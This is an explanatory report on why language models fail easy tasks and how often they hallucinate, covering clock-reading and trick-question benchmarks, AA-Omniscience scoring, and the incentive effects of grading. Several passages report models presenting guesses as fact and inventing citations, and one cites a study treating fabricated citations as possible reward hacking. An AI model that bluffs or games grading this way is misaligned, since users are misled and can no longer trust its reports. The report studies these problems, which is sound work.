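*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024 by Lexin Zhou and others, gave good evidence that making models bigger would not eliminate errors on easy tasks. It tested models up to GPT-4 on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Newer models had improved more on hard items than on easy ones, so no task was easy enough for users to trust the answer completely. The newer models also gave wrong answers to questions that older ones would have avoided answering.

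That paper is now mostly of historical interest. GPT models have made large gains on Humanity's First Exam within a year, and a company's larger models are generally more reliable on it than its smaller ones. Exceptions include Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon, which has a family score of 85.8%, compared with 80.5% for the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon.

**Letters.** Leading models in 2024 often miscounted the r's in "strawberry" as two. Models that write out their reasoning can spell the word first and then count, and the best of them now rarely fail this kind of task. Humanity's First Exam has related questions about reversing and editing strings, which are in the text group in the table above. Four models had family scores of 96% or more in that group, but GPT-6.2 Astra fell to 57.2% at low effort, when it averaged 14 reasoning tokens (pieces of text) per question across the whole exam. At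 its highest effort it still averaged only 204. The fix therefore takes few tokens, but it depends on the model writing out its working.

**Arithmetic.** When they reason, the best models now seldom make mistakes like the one from 2024 about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The exam has only three families on basic calculation, so it provides little evidence about arithmetic alone. It does include 132 slips in simple text procedures, and small models made 111 of them. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. A company that uses a small model to save money can still get errors that large models almost never make.

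Models learned to read clocks later, and still do it much worse than people. Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test with 180 clock faces, in September 2025. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 13.3% and that GPT-5 scored 8.4%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a best score of 50.1%, against 90.1% for people. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best score had reached 66.7% by September 2026.

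The size of this rise is uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.9% on a later ClockBench leaderboard, so something about the test or the model had changed. The test is also harder than reading a kitchen clock. A model has to decide whether the hands show a possible time, and in other questions it has to add time, rotate a hand or convert to another time zone. Reasoning did not help here either. On the later leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 at high effort 11.1%, while Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its "thinking" one.

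**Trick questions.** *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (2024) found that well-regarded models of the time failed simple questions about logic, space and language, and that better prompts could prevent some of the mistakes. Models have since improved on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions, many of them trick questions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on an older copy of the SimpleBench page, and Claude Fable scores 81.9% on the current one. People scored 83.7%, but according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, this figure comes from giving some of the questions to nine people. That sample is far too small to show that people still lead.

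Models still make mistakes on altered versions of familiar puzzles. In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of a question instead or accepted a false premise. For example, one model gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle whose key condition had been changed.

### What reaches the model

One explanation for these errors is that models receive text and pictures in a different form than people do. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often several letters long. "Strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number, so the model must have learned which letters each token contains. When the model spells the word out, each letter usually gets its own token, which makes the letters easy to count. The large effect of reasoning on string questions fits this explanation. But reasoning also helps with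 sorting and logic, where letters matter less, so tokens are only part of the explanation.

A vision encoder typically converts small patches of an image into lists of numbers for the language model to process. If those numbers do not record which of two overlapping keys is in front, the model cannot recover that information by reasoning. This would explain why extra effort adds so little and why hidden objects cause trouble. ClockBench offers a slightly different hypothesis, that reading clocks requires reasoning in images instead of text.

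We can't tell from the results which of these is right, because the encoder might pass on the detail and the language model might fail to use it. Researchers could check by training a small program to predict the answer from the encoder's output alone. If it succeeded, the output must contain the information. Whatever the cause, current technology doesn't impose a fixed limit, since the vision scores of the nine best models range from 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

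### What the training data contained

Models also do better on what was common in their training data. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), which tests how well models read clocks and other instruments, found that many models tend to answer "10:10", the time watches usually show in advertisements, whatever time a clock shows. The two models analysed in more detail also gave too many multiples of ten, and their thinking mode did not correct this.

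The same habit can produce correct answers. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 misread an ammeter showing 20 amperes as 26, while the smaller GPT-5 Mini was unsure and correctly guessed 20. In Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why*, the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama similarly notes that ChatGPT solved a classic puzzle with three light switches, but perhaps only because the solution was in its training data. He also attributes all of ChatGPT's correct logic to the logic in that data. This is hard to accept for current models, which have proved previously unproved theorems, but it may well be true for famous riddles.

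Bhatia's sliding-puzzle model shows how a model trained by imitation can still fail easy cases. It solved almost every random board but failed on one that was a single move from completion. Bhatia encoded each solved puzzle as a sentence, with 16 tokens for the starting board, one token for each tile moved, and a full stop once the tiles were in order. An algorithm produced the training sentences, and the model learned to predict the next token. On nearly all the random test boards, the model made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made.

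The model could not have memorised these solutions, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards. It had learned a procedure that worked only from a well-scrambled start. Bhatia also gave it a board that was already in order, where the correct response was to stop immediately, but the model made a few moves and then lost.

Easy starting boards are so rare that the training sentences probably included none. Each sentence did reach a board one move from completion, but at the end of its solution. The model could make the last move after a long solution, but not when the same kind of board came at the start.

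Something similar may happen when a large model is given an altered riddle whose opening often appeared in its training data with the usual continuation. The comparison is loose, because large models train on far more varied material and can reason before they answer.

### Training on what can be graded

Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding answers that a program can check. Mathematics and software suit this method well, which probably helps explain why models are so strong at them. The method doesn't explain why models are weak at counting objects or reading clocks. These tasks are as easy to grade as arithmetic, since a program can draw a million clocks and record the time each one shows. But developers also have to think a skill is worth the effort of training, and until recently few may have thought so about reading clocks.

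Developers may have to fix each weakness separately. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes failures by models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 on simple problems, including a sliding puzzle. According to the post, training on these tasks would have removed the failures, but all the models' other training did not, so the models might be poor at anything new.

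The gains on Humanity's First Exam count against this worry. Google published the exam only on 24 November 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*), so OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-6.2 Astra on its questions. That model still failed far fewer of them than GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers may have trained on similar questions, since the mistakes the exam is based on had circulated widely on social media. But the final exam covers 20 skills, so some of the improvement was probably general.

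### Easy for whom?

Some of the jaggedness comes from defining "easy" by what people find easy. On the candidate seeds, people did worst on the group with arithmetic and symbols (76%) and best on vision (84%). On the final seeds, the order was reversed for models, which scored 98% on the arithmetic and symbols group and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right.

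People's mistakes can seem just as odd when judged against what models do easily. Three of four people left out a letter or added one when asked to list the capital letters in a sentence. Three of four also named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. Seeds that all four people solved were no easier for models than seeds that only three solved. If the exam's writers had started from tasks that are easy for models, they could have written a test on which people's performance looked jagged.

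The filter may have exaggerated this reversal. The writers probably needed fairly intricate logic questions, which are also hard for people, to make a model fail, whereas a simple picture was enough to cause a counting error. A difference between what is hard for models and what is hard for people could explain why models are worse at counting than at logic, but not why a model answers three questions in a family correctly on every attempt and fails the fourth.

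## Have hallucinations become rarer from one model generation to the next?

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case or a wrong date. On difficult factual questions, the best models of December 2026 give far fewer false answers than the best models of November 2025, mainly because they answer more of the questions correctly. On the questions they can't answer correctly, many of them still give a false answer, instead of declining to answer, about as often as some models did a year earlier.

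### Three ways to score the same answers

The results of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, are detailed enough to separate these two trends. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The models answer without web search or other tools. They are told to give only the answer, and to admit it if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

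One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A second model, which does the grading, would mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining answers, the three measures are:

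accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is positive only if a model gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Some of these wrong answers are near misses. Under the grader's instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the correct answer is version 1.5.0 of a program.

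The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which include those it left unanswered. Readers often mistake it for the share of all answers that are false, and a news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes it that way. But the article also reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same answers because they add up to 142%. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions a model did not get right gives the share of all questions it got wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro, that is 88% of 46%, or about 40%.

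### Fewer false answers

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference, about 12%, is the share of questions it got wrong, which is about 57% of the 21% it did not get right. Because both published figures are rounded, the true value of that 57% could be from about 51% to 63%.

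The same calculation works for other models. In the table, an asterisk marks a hallucination rate computed from the accuracy and the net score. The last two columns are also computed, and the last one leaves out abstentions and partial answers.

| Model and date of result | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers that were right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
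| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | 54% | 88% | 40% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 86%* | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 73%* | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | 57%* | 12% | 13% |

GPT-5.5's accuracy figure comes from the April 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, and its net score of 20 comes from *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Claude Fable 5.1's results come from a later version of the *AA-Omniscience* page.

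Claude 4.5 Haiku shows how the hallucination rate alone can mislead. It had the lowest rate at launch, but its knowledge was so limited that 58% of the answers it did give were wrong, slightly more than for GPT-5. Its advantage over GPT-5 was that it gave far fewer definite answers.

Most of the difference in the share of wrong answers between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 comes from knowledge. If GPT-5 had kept its hallucination rate of 81% but reached an accuracy of 79%, its share of wrong answers would have fallen from 49% to 17%. If it had kept its accuracy but lowered its hallucination rate to 57%, the share would have been 35%.

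However, the two results come from different versions of the test, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Artificial Analysis cut the benchmark to 3,000 questions in version 1.1, released in October 2026. It removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors, and added new ones. It says scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

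Most models have a lower net score on the new version, so the change probably makes the year's progress look smaller than it was. Correcting the answer key has the opposite effect, and it matters more for strong models. If the key were wrong on 3% of questions, those mistakes could account for a quarter of the errors of a model that misses 12%, but only about a sixteenth for one that misses 49%. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a fall from 49% to 12%. Error rates had also already fallen considerably on the old version, where Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on 24% of questions.

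### Guessing did not decline steadily

Among Anthropic's strongest models, false answers have become rarer but guessing has not. Claude 4.1 Opus had a hallucination rate of 48%. The rate rose to 58% with its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, which had an accuracy of 43%, and to about 73% with Claude Fable 5.1. It then fell to about 57% with Claude Fable 5.2. That is still higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's rate, although Claude Fable 5.2 gives fewer than half as many wrong answers.

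The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models rose from 81% for GPT-5 to about 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis notes that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy also rose, by four points, so the model did not become more cautious at the expense of correct answers. Its share of wrong answers must have fallen by at least 45% compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) later reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This may not be a real increase, because Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra on the old questions and GPT-6.2 Astra on the new ones.

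Google's models changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on 88% of the questions it didn't get right. Less than a year later, the rate for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives lower hallucination as one of the two main reasons for the model's gain on the firm's general index. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out within two months of Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of about 59%.

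The hallucination rate is hard to compare across model generations because its denominator, the number of questions a model does not answer correctly, shrinks as models learn. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. Its hallucination rate is 25 out of 50, or 50%. If its successor learns the answers to 20 of the questions the old model abstained on, the rate rises to 25 out of 30, or 83%, even though the successor gives no new false answers. If the successor instead learns the answers to 20 of the questions the old model got wrong, the rate falls to 5 out of 30, or 17%.

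Part of the rise at Anthropic could come from models learning the answers to questions they used to decline. To find out, testers would have to compare two generations on the questions that both fail. The change at Google is too large to come only from models learning more answers. Even if Gemini 4 Argon had learned the answers to all but a few of the questions Gemini 3 Pro got wrong, it would still have to abstain or answer partially about 24 times for each wrong answer.

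### Capable models are not always the cautious ones

More capable models don't necessarily guess less. In November 2025, MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, but had poor net scores because they often guessed. Llama 3.1 405B, a much weaker model by general measures, had a better net score than both. Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models know more but don't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

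That remained true a year later. GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 on both the Intelligence Index and factual accuracy, and had a hallucination rate of 59%. The lowest rates in December 2026 were 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. In September the lowest was 1%, for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B. A small model can reach such a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, which is honest but doesn't help someone who needs the answer.

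Gemini 4 Carbon is better evidence that knowledge and caution can go together. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that it had the best result of any model then tested on AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Hallucination rates therefore depend on the settings, as other scores do, and more reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more careful.

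General rankings barely reflect such differences. The current Intelligence Index gives factual accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate dropped from 59% to 4% and nothing else changed, its index would rise by less than three points. But hallucination rates can still affect the order of closely ranked models. At their top settings, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 on the index and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59, and Gemini 4 Carbon's lower hallucination rate alone gives it an advantage of about two points.

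### The best model depends on the subject

No model led in all six subject areas of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast ranked only sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A laboratory that chose by overall rank would have passed over a model that suited it fairly well.

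These rankings use the net score, so they combine knowledge with caution. They are also unreliable for single topics, because version 1.1 spreads 3,000 questions over 42 topics, an average of about 71 each. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error on 71 questions is nearly five percentage points, which is more than the difference between many neighbouring models. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so a good result in law is weak evidence about Brazilian law, for example.

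### A rise between generations in 2025

The best-known case of a newer model hallucinating more than an older one comes from OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025. OpenAI tested both on PersonQA, its set of questions about public figures, and compared them with o1, the previous reasoning model.

| Model | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
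| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct ones and more false ones. This fits the figures for o3, which gained 12 points in correct answers and 17 points in false ones over o1 and left far fewer questions unanswered. It doesn't fit o4-mini, which gave fewer correct answers than o1 and three times as many false ones. OpenAI attributed this to o4-mini's size, since small models know less about the world. But knowing less doesn't by itself make a model give false answers, as the tiny models on AA-Omniscience show.

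The company found a similar pattern on SimpleQA, a public set of 4,326 short factual questions that it had released in 2024. o3 answered 49% of the questions correctly and 51% incorrectly, so it almost never abstained. o1 answered 47% correctly and 44% incorrectly. o3 scored slightly higher on accuracy, the usual measure, but it also guessed on nearly all of the questions that o1 had declined.

Google researchers later checked SimpleQA, removed faulty and repetitive questions, and published a set of 1,000 as SimpleQA Verified. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of these correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a large gain in knowledge, but Gemini 3 Pro also had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience, so users can infer little from a model's accuracy on short questions about what it does when it doesn't know the answer.

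### Documents and citations

A model can also make a false statement about a document it has just received. Knowing more facts doesn't prevent this, because the answer is supposed to come from the document. Vectara, a company that sells search software, measures such errors by asking models to summarise articles and checking each summary for claims that the article does not support. On its original set of short articles, many leading models of early 2025 had such claims in fewer than 2% of their summaries. In November 2025, Vectara switched to longer, more difficult articles, and the rate for several reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, was above 10%. The rate rose because the articles were harder, not because the models had become worse, so neither figure is a general rate for summaries.

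Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, penalizes such errors more severely. It gives agents 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and compares everything they write with the source documents. Work that meets every other requirement still scores zero if it contains one material hallucination. This is close to the standard a law firm would apply, since one invented clause can make a contract unusable. However, a low score may reflect missing content as well as false content, so the score can't replace a hallucination rate.

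When long answers include citations, readers may also trust a statement simply because a link follows it. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) compared models' answers to medical questions with the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30% of individual statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. An unsupported statement can still be true, so 30% is not the share of false statements. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so the result illustrates the problem but is less useful as an estimate for current models.

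### What web search changes

Most people use chatbots that can search the web, while AA-Omniscience tests models' factual knowledge without that help. Search should remove many false answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that with search turned on, the model's answers to typical ChatGPT requests were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. When GPT-5 also reasoned at length, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one. These figures are relative and come from the developer, but they indicate that the rise in hallucinations with o3 was not the start of a trend.

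A model's own knowledge still matters when the model can search. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", which among programmers usually means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and return a well-sourced answer to the wrong question.

The model also has to recognise that it needs to search. Suppose a chatbot searches only when the model would otherwise not have given a definite answer, and the search always finds the right one. The only errors left would be wrong answers the model gave without searching. Claude 4.5 Haiku would have got 22% of the original AA-Omniscience questions wrong and GPT-5 49%, even though Haiku knew less than half as much. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious models with little knowledge may suit systems that pass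 questions on to other tools. Real search is less reliable than in this example, and many products search even when the model is confident, which reduces the difference.

### Errors in everyday use

Tests of finished chatbots include the effects of search, product instructions and the questions people actually ask. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had journalists assess AI assistants' answers about the news. Voronoi reports that the assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases, a figure that counts any significant problem, most often poor sourcing. About 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, which include outdated information as well as invented details. The lower figure is the better one to compare with a test of false statements.

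NPR reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) on a more recent test, in which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics for the US midterm elections of November 2026. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

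Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the ordinary website. Voters are unlikely to use the developer interface, so this objection would matter a good deal if the nonprofit had tested only there. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website, which makes inactive safeguards a weaker explanation for an error rate of one in three. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

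In AA-Omniscience's November results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a slightly higher hallucination rate than Anthropic's strongest models, yet ChatGPT made far fewer errors about voting than Claude in the nonprofit's test. The two tests measure different things. AA-Omniscience covers settled facts that a model could have learned in training, whereas voting rules differ by state and can change shortly before an election. A chatbot answers questions about them well if it looks up the current rule and reads it correctly. An outdated answer may have been true when the model learned it, so the nonprofit's figure includes errors that a test of whether models guess when they don't know the answer would not catch.

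## Why do models guess when they do not know, and can grading change it?

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai co-wrote the best-known explanation for such answers, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that false answers arise in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and persist because most tests reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance. The same group published a revised version with new experiments in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

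### How pretraining produces errors

False statements in the training text are an obvious cause of false answers, but Kalai and colleagues show that errors would occur even without them. Their proof links two tasks, producing valid statements and sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Anyone can use a language model as a sorter by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that produced only valid statements would be a good sorter, so where sorting is impossible, the model must make errors. The bound is:

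error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

The sorting test is half valid statements and half randomly chosen errors. V is the largest number of valid responses to any question, and E is the smallest number of plausible wrong responses. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. This mismatch should be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

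Suppose a fifth of the birthdays a model is asked for never appeared in its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the sorter does no better than a coin toss on that fifth, and its overall error is 10%. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The bound is 20% minus 0.5% minus δ, so a model with a small δ gives a wrong date almost a fifth of the time.

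Alan Turing found a way to estimate the share of facts that are missing from a text. If 20% of the birthday statements in a sample are about a person who appears only once, then about 20% of further statements will be about someone new. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model should then hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the text.

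The exact theorem also subtracts an allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million birthday statements, this allowance and the V/E term lower the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to 18%. With a million statements, they lower it to about 8%, and with a thousand, the theorem gives no guarantee.

### What the bound says about finished models

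The bound applies to models whose probabilities still match their training text. Developers then train these models further, and Kalai and colleagues expect a well-trained assistant to depart from those probabilities, so the bound sets no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. It adds that abstaining can be easier for a small model. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

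Invented references fit the theory less well. Publications usually appear in several places, so few should be one-off facts, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can also err because it represents a fact badly, even when the fact occurs often. This is reasonable, but it means the share of one-off facts can't predict hallucinations on every subject.

Later training may matter more for fabricated references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested 12 versions of open models from different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the pretrained versions to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations also sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained versions, but not in the pretrained ones.

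A program that scored only surface features of the citations scored the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. Training that rewards answers for looking well sourced could therefore encourage models to invent citations. But Naboulsi didn't vary the reward during training, and ordinary instruction-following could explain the same results. Naboulsi also predicted an extra increase in invented citations on the questions most likely to prompt them, but the study didn't find one.

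### Why a guess pays

Suppose a model is 20% sure of an answer. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Over 100 such questions, a model that guesses scores about 20 points more than one that answers "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6 points on average, and the model that guesses scores about 60 points less.

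Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should never abstain, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower in the first test because it abstained more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

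The researchers also reviewed ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards. Nine of them, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a reply with some invented facts could score 5 or 6. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so they can end up favouring models that guess, even if they never train on the tests.

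### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is better than abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner solves L/(1 + L) = t, which gives a penalty of L = t/(1 − t).

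| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score at 20% confidence | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Giving t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentives. No single threshold suits every use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how much weight a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model that adapts to the rule can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. They concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that does well under open rubrics could still guess too much in ordinary conversations.

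Penalizing wrong answers also makes abstaining look fairly good. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that always abstained would have had a net score of 0 and ranked fourth of 36 when AA-Omniscience launched. In practice, the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. Anyone who checks accuracy as well as the net score would also notice a model that always abstained, because its accuracy would be zero.

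### Correct answers lost

Abstaining always risks withholding a correct answer. To measure this risk, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed and abstained if they did not. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, without the check | Correct, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
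|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check prevented more wrong answers than correct ones for all four models, but the ratio was much better for some than for others. GPT-5 avoided about four errors for each correct answer it lost, and Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two. The check is worthwhile for all four if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a correct one. It lowers all four models' scores on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, so a developer who wants to rank first there has a reason to leave it out.

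GPT-5-mini lost less through its own caution. Its rate of correct answers was about 6 points lower than when it was told to guess, and its rate of wrong answers was about 56 points lower. But most of its guesses would have been wrong, so it had fewer correct answers to lose than a model that knows more.

### Do models know what they do not know?

Rewarding abstention helps only if a model can tell when to abstain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of OpenAI's thesis, argues that a model cannot detect when an answer lacks a basis in fact and so can learn abstention only as another pattern of words.

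The GPT-5-mini results are evidence against the claim that a model can't tell when to abstain. About 43% of the answers it chose to give were correct. When instructed to guess, it answered a further 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only about 6 points, which suggests that roughly 9% of the additional answers were correct. It had therefore abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Abstaining on those questions reduces false answers whether it reflects self-knowledge or a learned pattern.

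A more moderate objection is that models can tell right answers from wrong ones, but not well enough. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls this ability discrimination and separates it from calibration. As with assessors, a model can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly.

The AUROC of a model's confidence is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, it is usually between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. The share of correct answers discarded was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

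This is a good reason not to expect a penalty to remove errors without also removing some correct answers. But several of the studies tested older models such as GPT-4, and Gemini 4 Carbon has since combined a very low hallucination rate with the best AA-Omniscience result of any model then tested. It evidently did not withhold most of the answers it would have got right. Testers would have to make it answer every question to find out how many it does withhold, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

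Yona and colleagues would rather have models express doubt than abstain. A model would say "I am uncertain" when it would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Users would still see answers that are uncertain but correct, and an agent could use the same signal to decide when to search. The signal doesn't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Users may also ignore the warning, which is one reason Kalai and colleagues think withholding a doubtful answer is often better.

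### Does stating the penalty change what models do?

The four models in the Nature paper did respond to open rubrics. With a stated penalty of 1 and no consistency check, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 43 to 46. The models also abstained more as the penalty increased, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four would still have scored higher by never answering.

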